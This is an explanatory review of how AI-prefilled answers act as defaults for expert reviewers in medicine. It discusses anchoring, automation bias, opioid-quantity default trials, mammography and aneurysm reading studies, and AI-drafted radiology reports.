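# AI-Prefilled Recommendations as Defaults for Expert Reviewers

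## How a prefilled answer becomes a default

A prefilled recommendation is an answer that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has already entered as a label, in a form field or as a passage of text when an expert opens a case. The expert then approves or edits it. Hospitals use prefilled recommendations for prescriptions, visit notes and medical images, and they have experts review them largely to catch the AI's mistakes. How many mistakes an expert catches depends partly on how the prefilled answer influences the expert's own judgment. Psychologists studied this kind of influence for decades before AI systems supplied the answers, under the names default effect, anchoring and automation bias.

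A doctor tells a patient that she will prescribe an antibiotic, finishes the appointment and opens the order screen. The form already contains the drug, dose, frequency and pharmacy, with an approve button beneath them. Vendors sell software that works roughly like this. Oracle Health, which makes electronic health records, has an AI agent that listens to the visit and infers the likely dose, frequency and preferred pharmacy from the patient's history and the physician's saved favourites. The agent produces an order that is ready to review, according to the trade outlet HLTH (2026). *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the same agent drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging and referrals, which the physician reviews and approves. Healthcare Dive reports that Oracle's competitor Epic requires clinicians to review the notes and orders that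 its own tool drafts.

A default is the option that takes effect unless the person acts to change it. Once the doctor decides to place an order, the prefilled dose is the default, because it will be ordered unless she changes it. Until then, the default is no order, since nothing reaches the pharmacy if she walks away from the screen. If the software had shown the same dose in a side panel next to an empty field, she would have had to type a dose either way, and agreeing would have taken about as much effort as disagreeing.

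### Labels, fields and drafts

The work needed to change a prefilled answer depends on the answer's form. A suggested label is one choice from a short list, such as a grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious a mammogram (a breast X-ray) is. A radiologist can change the grade in a click or two, but reading the image well enough to know that the grade is wrong takes longer.

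To change a prefilled value, such as a dose, a measurement or a number of tablets, an expert has to delete it and type another, which means having another value in mind. Experts may also compromise between the prefilled value and their own judgment. For example, an expert who would have entered 10 in an empty field may doubt a prefilled 20 but settle on 15.

Drafted text is the hardest kind of default to override. One approval covers every statement, so the expert has to check each sentence against what happened in the visit or what the scan shows, and rewrite whatever is wrong. The draft may also omit something, and since no empty box marks the gap, the expert can notice it only by knowing what should be there.

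Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts conventional instruments such as laboratory analyzers, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, with AI systems, which supply the interpretation. Prefilling goes further by entering that interpretation where the clinician would have entered their own.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring means that a judgment stays too close to the first value or answer a person sees. *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring* retells an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who described anchoring. They had people spin a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimate how many African countries were in the United Nations. People whose wheel stopped at 65 gave higher estimates, though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Anchors in medicine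 usually do carry some information. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* gives as examples a triage label, a preliminary test result and another clinician's first impression. An AI's answer is also an informative anchor, so moving toward it is often sensible, but the expert may move just as far when the AI is wrong.

Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a doctor approves a suggested dose that is too high. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor doesn't check for a drug allergy because no warning appears, and the patient is allergic.

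Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They gave 120 Australian medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, nine prescribing scenarios each on a simulated ordering system. Every scenario included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios, the system offered no alerts, and the students knew this. In another third, it correctly flagged the dangerous drug. In the rest, it missed the dangerous drug and falsely flagged a safe one. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and a standard drug reference was available on the same screens.

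With no alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced that to 8.3%, but when alerts were in use and one failed to appear, the students missed the drug in 77.8% of scenarios. Commission errors, in which students withheld a safe drug, rose even more, from 7.4% of scenarios without alerts to 64.3% after a false alert.

The 49.1% is the unaided baseline, meaning how the same students do on the same cases with no machine output. Measured against it, the missing alert accounts for about 29 percentage points of the misses, not 78, and the instruction to double-check was not enough to prevent them. By a rough calculation using this baseline, such alerts would have to be right in about two scenarios out of three to leave the students better off than no alerts at all. This assumes that a missed danger and a withheld safe drug are equally bad, and that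 students would go on reacting as they did here. The numbers do not transfer to other reviews, because the participants were students rather than specialists and an alert is not a prefilled answer.

Anchoring and automation bias can shift a recorded answer in the same way, toward the AI's. Suppose a pathologist would have put the share of tumor cells on a slide at 40%, but the AI has entered 70%. If she approves 70% without studying the slide, that is automation bias. If she studies the slide carefully and enters 55%, she has done her own checking, but the AI's figure has still anchored her estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring as a facet of automation bias, particularly where people adjust too little away from faulty output, and in practice researchers often cannot separate the two. A default is a feature of the form rather than of anyone's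 thinking. It can influence people even when it doesn't reflect a machine's judgment, and automation bias can arise without a default, as Lyell's students showed.

Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people opened all the information that would have exposed the machine's mistake and still made the commission error, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A log showing that a reviewer opened the scan is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked it. Omission errors can occur without a visible recommendation. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes clinicians who take a low risk score or a missing alert as active reassurance. An empty findings field in an AI-prepared form could reassure reviewers in the same way.

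### Why people keep defaults

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, set out the three usual explanations: effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence.

Effort includes both the physical work of responding and the mental work of deciding what one wants. For an expert reviewer, the mental work is judging the case, which takes far more effort than entering the answer. Making the edit button easier to use reduces only the physical work.

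Implied endorsement means that people take the default as advice from whoever designed the form. On an ordinary form, they have to guess the designer's intentions. An AI's answer is openly a recommendation, so its influence as an endorsement depends on how much the reviewer trusts the source.

Reference dependence means that people treat the default as something they already have and judge each alternative as a gain or loss relative to it. Dinner and colleagues link this to memory. They propose that people gather reasons for one side at a time, and that the default determines which side comes first. In their account, people think of more reasons for the first side, and doing so partly blocks recall of reasons for the other.

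In their experiment, participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their house, fitted either old incandescent bulbs or efficient fluorescent ones, and now offered to swap them for the other kind for free. Of the 190 people in the analysis, 43.8% of those who started with incandescent bulbs chose incandescent, compared with 20.2% of those who started with fluorescent. Everyone wrote down their thoughts before choosing. They listed more advantages for the bulb already in place, and listed them earlier. The balance of those thoughts statistically accounted for the default's effect on the choice. Neither how easy people said the choice was nor what they thought the contractor wanted predicted whether they kept the default. But both measures relied on people's own reports after the fact, which are a poor way to detect either influence. If expert review works the same way, a reviewer who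 opens a case with the answer already filled in will start by thinking of reasons to support it. In a later experiment, the researchers found that changing the order in which people considered their reasons could weaken the default effect.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 people. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no outcome. The results varied widely, with 46 clearly positive, ten showing no significant effect and two showing lower uptake. Two coders rated how strongly each study's design would have triggered each of the three mechanisms. Defaults worked better where they looked like an endorsement or like the status quo, but the ease of keeping them made no measurable difference. The light-bulb experiment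 had found the status quo effect but not the endorsement effect.

Effort may still matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that the coders' ratings are noisy and that few of the studies varied the effort of opting out. That effort varies a good deal in real systems. Chile, for instance, used to let people opt out of being organ donors by ticking a box, but later required a notarized statement.

### Opioid orders

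Much of the evidence on physicians comes from the tablet quantity field on electronic opioid prescriptions. When American doctors order an opioid painkiller electronically, this field is often already filled in. Someone set the number in advance for all patients, so it is not based on an AI's assessment of the individual patient.

For *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020) changed the default number of tablets in opioid prescriptions at two California emergency departments without telling the prescribers. The old defaults were 20 tablets at the UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco and 12 at Highland Hospital in Oakland, according to *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* (Fernandez, 2020), UCSF's own account of the study. Over five four-week blocks, the researchers randomly switched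 the default between 5, 10, 15 and a blank field that required prescribers to type a number. Prescribers decided who received opioids and could enter any quantity. During the study, 104 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote 4,320 prescriptions.

Prescribers ordered 0.19 more tablets for each extra tablet in the default (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), so a default ten tablets higher was associated with about two more tablets for the patient. The average prescription before the study was for 14.8 tablets. A figure of 0 would mean that prescribers ignored the default, and 1 that they followed it tablet for tablet. This scale is much like the weight of advice, a measure of how far people move toward a recommendation.

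The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (HCPLive, 2020) reports that the estimate fell to 0.08 tablets (0.04 to 0.12) in a model that included other variables. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six settings, which include the old defaults, the lower default was associated with fewer tablets in eight, more in one, and no difference in six. The response was also nonlinear. Prescribers gave 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of 10, and also 1.8 fewer than with a default of 15. The share of prescriptions for 12 tablets or fewer was highest, at 76.4%, with the default of 12 rather than 5 or 10. Perhaps prescribers overrode defaults they thought too low and then chose more than 12. But 12 was also the old setting at Highland, so that comparison may partly reflect a difference between the two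 hospitals.

Prescribers seem not to notice a default's influence. White, Christensen and colleagues (2019) introduced a default of 15 pills in two health systems (*Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing*). In one, the share of prescriptions for exactly 15 pills rose from 15.9% to 37.2%; in the other, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2%, which could have been chance. The researchers then spoke with six prescribers and four other staff members. Most of the prescribers did not know that the default had changed, and they said they based their decisions on the patient's clinical characteristics. Although six is a small sample, an expert's assurance that a prefill does not influence them should carry little weight.

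The largest randomized test took place in the Bronx. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomly assigned 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments either to get a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions or to keep their existing settings, typically 30 or blank. The analysis covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. After adjustment, the new default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points and lowered the average prescription by 2.1 tablets.

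The share of small prescriptions rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites with the new default, but it also rose from 28.4% to 36.0% at the control sites, because doctors everywhere were becoming more careful with opioids. A before-and-after comparison without control sites would have made the default's effect look about twice as large as it was, which is a reason to discount White's figures somewhat. The 2.1-tablet estimate is less certain than the 7.6 points because it depends on the statistical adjustment. The unadjusted average fell further at the control sites (from 45.1 to 34.7 tablets) than at the others (from 32.2 to 25.3). The effect did not fade with familiarity, and the share of small prescriptions was a further 2 points higher in the following year than in the first six months.

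Prescribers choose different quantities when a number is already filled in than when they have to enter their own. After two emergency departments replaced manual entry with a default of 10 tablets, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, according to *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found that prescribing fell after an emergency department removed the default quantity for its most prescribed opioid. As far as the reported figures show, neither comparison had a control group like the Bronx one.

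In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) set the default to a three-day supply, in line with federal guidance. Accepting the default took 9 keystrokes, and ordering anything else took 24. At an academic practice in New York, the share of prescriptions within the guidance rose from 12% to 31%, and the researchers attributed about 11 points of that rise to the new default after allowing for existing trends. At a network of community clinics, where 44% of prescriptions already met the guidance, there was no significant change. The clinics' forms had previously been blank, so the default cut the keystrokes needed for a prescription within the guidance from 24 to 9. Yet doctors there wrote 147 such prescriptions in the six months after the change, compared with 148 in the six months before. The saved effort apparently did not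 sway doctors who already knew what they wanted to prescribe.

A default can also be wrong for some patients. Consultant360's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* reports a study of a health system that cut its default after surgery from 12 pills to eight. The average opioid dose prescribed at discharge fell, but refills rose by 2.3%, which suggests that some patients went home with too little. Bachhuber and colleagues found no overall rise in repeat prescriptions, but the new default in their study did increase them among patients on more tightly controlled opioids relative to patients on other opioids.

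Even so, a prescription for 10 tablets isn't clearly a mistake in the way that a missed tumor is, because 10 and 12 are both defensible for a sprained back and nothing on the order screen contradicts either. The opioid trials therefore show that a prefilled number influences physicians' decisions, but not whether physicians would keep a prefilled answer that the evidence in front of them refutes. The influence might be weaker in that case, because the expert has evidence against the answer. It might also be stronger, because an AI's label is based on the patient's own scan or chart, while a default tablet count is the same for everyone and deserves little deference. Mammograms allow a direct test because the researchers know which images show cancer. In the studies that Sánchez reviewed, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

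## Wrong AI labels in medical image reading

The steepest falls in Sánchez's review came from a mammography experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with a suggested grade for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

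| Radiologists | Average experience | Average time reading mammograms | Correct grade after a right suggestion | Correct grade after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experience figures come from two trade reports on the study: AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

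The last column gives each group's catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer corrected. In every group, the radiologists also changed between 18% and 20% of correct suggestions to wrong grades (the false override rate), so they were not simply copying the AI. Most of them would have done better by accepting all 40 suggestions, which would have given the correct grade for 70% of the mammograms. The group averages work out at about 62%, 64% and 71%, from least to most experienced.

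Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily drawn toward a grade that was too high. They had good reason to follow the AI, because they trusted it more than themselves. According to Diagnostic Imaging, their median rating was nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two out of ten for their own grading skill.

### The missing unaided baseline

The radiologists in Dratsch's study never graded the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. The 60-point gap for the inexperienced group is therefore the difference between their results with right suggestions and with wrong ones. It combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones.

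If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 75% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 55 percentage points and right ones raised it by only 5. The AI would then have to be right about 92% of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy overall. If they would have graded only 25% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 5 points and right ones raised it by 55, so even an AI that was right one time in ten would have helped slightly. The published results are compatible with both possibilities. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to grade than the other 28. A round of grading without AI would have shown both the radiologists' unaided accuracy and whether those 12 were harder.

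In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's answer matched it in 93 of those. The pathologist's diagnosis without AI had also been wrong in 81 of the 93, so only 12 went from right to wrong. Without this baseline, the AI might be blamed for all 93 errors. The AI may have moved some of the 81 from one wrong answer to another, but most of the matches probably occurred because the same slides were difficult for both the pathologists and the AI.

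In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, including a baseline reading without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 63% of cases correctly alone and 53% with inaccurate AI predictions. That ten-point loss is the effect of wrong advice compared with no advice. The gaps in Dratsch's table are much larger, but they measure something different.

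Sánchez raises two further objections to applying Dratsch's figures to hospitals. No patient's care depended on the grades, and an AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than the systems in clinical use. A lower error rate would give radiologists fewer chances to be misled, but it might also make them less watchful, so the share of AI errors they catch in practice could be higher or lower than in the experiment.

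### Cancers the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes made by a real AI. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial software from Lunit, which marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The software displayed areas scoring 10 or more.

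The researchers had deliberately included many of the software's errors in the set, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms on which it had marked something. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

The readers typically missed 61% of these cancers with AI, but they would have missed 29% without it. The 32-point difference is therefore the better estimate of the harm. It is still very large, even though the readers were experienced specialists. The additional misses are omission errors, like those Lyell's students made when an alert failed to appear.

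Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on cancers the AI had missed, readers fixated on the image slightly less often with AI (0.44 times per second) than without it (0.47). In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the undetected cancers to this reduced search. Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and treats the eye tracking as explaining the mechanism.

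The measured change, about one fewer pause over a 30-second reading, seems too small to settle whether readers overlooked the tumor or looked at it and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. The missing pause might have been the one on the tumor, but an average rate for the whole image cannot show where it was. A hospital that monitored only how long its radiologists looked at each image would probably not notice a change this small, even if their sensitivity had fallen by nearly half.

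All ten readers did the unaided round first, so the AI's effect is mixed with that of anything else that changed over the six weeks. If they had become less willing to call women back for further tests, they would have found fewer cancers even without the AI. The results for normal mammograms make this possibility harder to rule out.

### False alarms that made readers less suspicious

On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had marked, readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it, although one would expect more. Their median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%.

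These images were evidently difficult, since the readers had wrongly found most of them suspicious without any help. The readers raised fewer false alarms on them with the AI than without it, even though the AI had wrongly marked them. Without the unaided round, the experiment would have shown only that readers raised false alarms on 61% of these images, and it would have been natural to blame the AI.

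Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms, and they advise software companies to concentrate on reducing missed cancers. But a low score on a mark might itself have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had found something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. A reader already worried about an area could reasonably worry less after seeing a score of 35. If other marks had similarly low scores, we can learn little from the study about how readers respond to high-scoring false alarms.

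An earlier study of the same company's software found a similar pattern. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used 758 mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each one independently, and if either found it suspicious, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. The radiologists repeated the process with AI after six weeks. The software displayed marks scoring 10 or more, but counted a mammogram as suspicious only at a score of 40 or above.

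With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists' results moved at least halfway toward the AI's on both measures.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two ways that an AI can affect radiologists' errors. It can change how much evidence they require before raising an alarm, which reduces one type of error but increases another. Or it can cause them to accept wrong answers of every type, which only adds errors. The Karolinska and Taib results mostly fit the first pattern, so a hospital would see harm if it measured only missed cancers and a benefit if it measured only false alarms.

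It is hard to judge how good that trade was because the set contained so many cancers. The radiologists who had originally screened these women had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually sensed how common cancer was in the set and became quicker to raise an alarm. The AI, which its developers or earlier researchers had calibrated for ordinary screening, partly reversed this shift. In ordinary screening, it would have far fewer false alarms to remove. The study also had only three radiologists, two of whom were among its authors.

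The opioid trials left open whether doctors hold to their own judgment when the evidence supports it, and the Karolinska data help answer that. After seeing the AI's output, one reader dropped 30% of the findings they had graded 3, an uncertain grade, and the other dropped 48%. Neither dropped more than 10% of the findings they had graded 4 or 5. The AI had more influence where the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than where they were plain. With AI, the radiologists detected 15 fewer invasive cancers of up to 15 millimetres but only 6 fewer larger ones. Screening is meant to find small cancers early, so this pattern is not very reassuring.

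### A false alarm with a clear baseline

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested false alarms more directly in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst and bleed. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans. In ten of the scans, commercial AI software had mistaken at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in an artery, for an aneurysm.

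Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans came with AI in the first session and the other half in the second, so a general change between sessions would not be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Before starting, the radiologists saw five examples in which the AI was right, and the researchers instructed them to look at its marks before the original images. They entered their verdicts on a separate online form with no prefilled answers.

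The three inexperienced radiologists were residents with a year or less in neuroradiology. Without AI, they rated the falsely marked spots as "certainly normal" 19 times out of 30, compared with only 7 times with AI. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots with AI, up from 9 without it. The number of "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14 among three board-certified general radiologists, which could have been chance, and stayed at 19 among three board-certified neuroradiologists.

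The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while specialists found nearly all of them unaided. Telling residents to distrust the AI might therefore have prevented some unnecessary scans but led them to miss more aneurysms.

False alarms matter more in practice than their share of errors in this small set might suggest. Aneurysms are rare, and Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients have one, only about one in nine AI alarms would be real. A radiologist using such a system would mostly be rejecting its findings.

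The study did not test aneurysms that the AI missed. Many of the radiologists assumed that the company had tuned the software to miss very little and showed little concern about what it might overlook. Taib's readers lost the most accuracy when the AI missed something.

### When the AI is mostly right

Dratsch, Taib and Kim all put many AI errors in their test sets. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues instead used an AI that was highly accurate on the test set. Twelve breast screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, both with and without the AI. With it, their area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure of accuracy is the probability that a reader rates a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without. Sensitivity rose from 81.7%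 to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either rise could have been due to chance.

Eye tracking showed that with AI, the radiologists spent an average of 5.4 seconds on the area containing the lesion, up from 4.4, while the share of the breast that they examined closely fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is when the AI is accurate. But a radiologist who looks less at unmarked tissue is also less likely to find a cancer that the AI missed. The same change in attention could produce both the gain in this study and the loss in Taib's.

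Gommers also thinks that low scores reassured the radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. That fits the idea that weak marks made Taib's readers less suspicious.

AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, who points out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists working with it. Trusting the AI more would have made the radiologists more accurate on these mammograms, whereas Taib's readers would have found more of the missed cancers with less trust in AI. The right amount of trust depends on how often the system is wrong and whether the reader can tell when, so neither study supports a general instruction to trust or distrust AI.

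A Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading suggests that the benefits of AI can outweigh its harms in ordinary screening. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. If AI had caused radiologists to miss many cancers they would otherwise have found, some of those should have appeared between rounds.

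That is good evidence for the screening system as a whole, but it does not measure how often radiologists catch the AI's errors. An AI that finds many extra cancers can raise the total even if radiologists rarely notice the ones it misses. Testing whether expert review works as a check on the AI requires looking separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

### Whether experience protects

In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and inexperienced ones corrected 19.8%. Without a baseline for each group's accuracy when reading alone, these figures can't establish whether experience made radiologists less susceptible to wrong suggestions. If the experienced radiologists would have graded 75% of the mammograms correctly alone and the inexperienced ones 50%, wrong suggestions would have lowered each group's accuracy by about 30 percentage points.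 The experienced group would then have caught more errors only because they were better at reading mammograms to begin with.

This distinction may not matter much for staffing a review, since a hospital mainly wants reviewers who catch errors, whatever the reason. It matters more for predicting results in other settings, because an expert who is good at the task but as easily swayed as a less skilled one will still do worse with a bad AI than without AI.

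The aneurysm study is better evidence that experience reduces susceptibility. All three groups rated the falsely marked spots similarly without AI, and only the residents clearly changed their ratings when the marks appeared. But each group had just three people, and a group's total can stay the same when individual ratings change in opposite directions.

Experience seems to offer less protection when the AI misses something. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years of experience and still lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity. The study included no novices, so it cannot show whether they would have lost more. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarizes an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues of an earlier generation of software for marking mammograms. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among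 the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a false alarm directs the reader to a particular spot. A neuroradiologist who inspects it can recognize a harmless loop in an artery, having seen many before. When the AI misses a tumor, nothing directs the reader to it, so skill at judging suspicious spots helps only if the reader finds the tumor first. Skilled readers' detection rates can also fall further, because they would have found more of those tumors unaided. This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it by comparing novices and specialists on both kinds of error with and without AI.

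The Karolinska study cannot settle the question either, because the paper is inconsistent about which of its two readers was more experienced. After seeing the AI's output, one reader dropped 41% of their suspicious findings and the other dropped 21%.

Experience may not predict how a particular radiologist will respond to AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analyzed 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict whether AI would help or harm a radiologist's performance. The study measured the overall effect of AI rather than resistance to its mistakes, so it does not contradict the aneurysm results. But its sample was far larger than the groups of three and five that provide most of the evidence that experience helps.

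A group average can also hide one reader who is strongly influenced by the software. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without software-drawn boxes around possible abnormalities. When the boxes were right, one radiologist's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 99.0%. When the software missed something, the same radiologist's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 16.7%, while the other two did slightly better with the software. A hospital would need to test its reviewers individually to find those who respond this way.

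Resisting the AI also leads to errors when the AI is right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessed images of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one despite a correct AI suggestion. Non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake when the AI's suggestion was right. Judging reviewers only by how often they reject wrong suggestions would favor people who reject every suggestion.

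Even a radiologist who sees that the AI is wrong may act on its answer. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw cancer risk estimates from a large language model. When the estimate was wrong, some trainees still chose the correct BI-RADS grade. But in 19.4% of those cases, they changed their recommendation for the patient's care to follow the AI, which a test that scored only the grade would have missed.

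## Prefilled fields and draft reports in radiology

In the aneurysm study, radiologists saw the AI's marks but entered their verdicts on a separate, blank form. Newer software drafts the report, and the radiologist edits and signs it. For example, First Read, from the company Aidoc, drafts chest X-ray reports. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave it a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not permit sale, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

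A radiologist who writes a report from scratch chooses to make every statement in it. If she never considers whether there is fluid around the lungs, the report doesn't mention it, and the doctor who ordered the X-ray can notice the gap and ask. A prefilled report already contains the words "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) when she starts. If she never considers the question, she signs the statement anyway, and nobody reading the report can tell whether she judged that there was no fluid or overlooked the question.

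Radiologists used defaults before AI, since many of them start from a template that describes a normal scan and change whatever doesn't fit. For many hospitals, then, an AI draft would replace an existing default rather than a blank page. If a radiologist overlooks a line in the template, it stays "normal", so the only errors that result are missed findings. An overlooked line in an AI draft is probably right more often, because the AI has analyzed this patient's scan, but it can also report disease that isn't there.

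### One template, two sets of defaults

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a prefilled form directly. Eight readers at University Hospital Aachen in Germany reported on the same 35 chest X-rays of intensive care patients in three sessions at least two weeks apart. They typed free text in the first session and used a template with drop-down lists for heart size, lung congestion, fluid, opacities and collapsed lung tissue in the second. In the third, they used the same template with the AI's grades already entered, which they could keep or change. Four readers were novices (two medical students and two junior residents) who had reported an average of 75 chest X-rays, and the other four were residents who had reported an average of about 4,500.

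The researchers compared the reports with the majority vote of six expert radiologists using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The version they used weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so calling a severe finding mild, two grades off, counts four times as much as calling it moderate. A kappa of 0.60 means the weighted disagreement was 40% of what chance would produce.

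| | Free text | Template preset to normal | Template prefilled by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, all readers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Kappa, novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Kappa, more experienced readers | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Seconds per X-ray, all readers | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Seconds looking at the X-ray, novices | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Seconds looking at the X-ray, more experienced readers | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
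| Findings missed, all readers | 137 | 107 | 89 |
| False findings, all readers | 371 | 451 | 311 |

The prefilled template was the fastest and most accurate. It also came last in a fixed order, so readers were seeing each X-ray for the third time when the AI's answers appeared. Khoobi and colleagues argue that memory of the images can't explain the gain, because accuracy hardly changed between the first session and the second. That argument is reasonable for accuracy but weaker for speed, because readers had practiced with the template before they got the prefilled version.

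In the template without AI, the researchers had set every field to "none" or "normal", so a reader who changed nothing reported a healthy chest. If readers had relied on these defaults, they should have missed more findings than in free text. The more experienced readers did miss slightly more (70 against 59), but the novices missed far fewer (37 against 78) and reported many more false findings (291 against 196). The default of "normal" therefore did not make the novices report more normal chests, perhaps because the list of named fields prompted them to look for something to enter in each. When the AI's grades replaced that default, false findings fell by 140 and missed findings by only 18. Most of the AI's benefit over the ordinary template thus came from fewer reports of disease that the experts did not see, much as AI made mammogram readers less suspicious.

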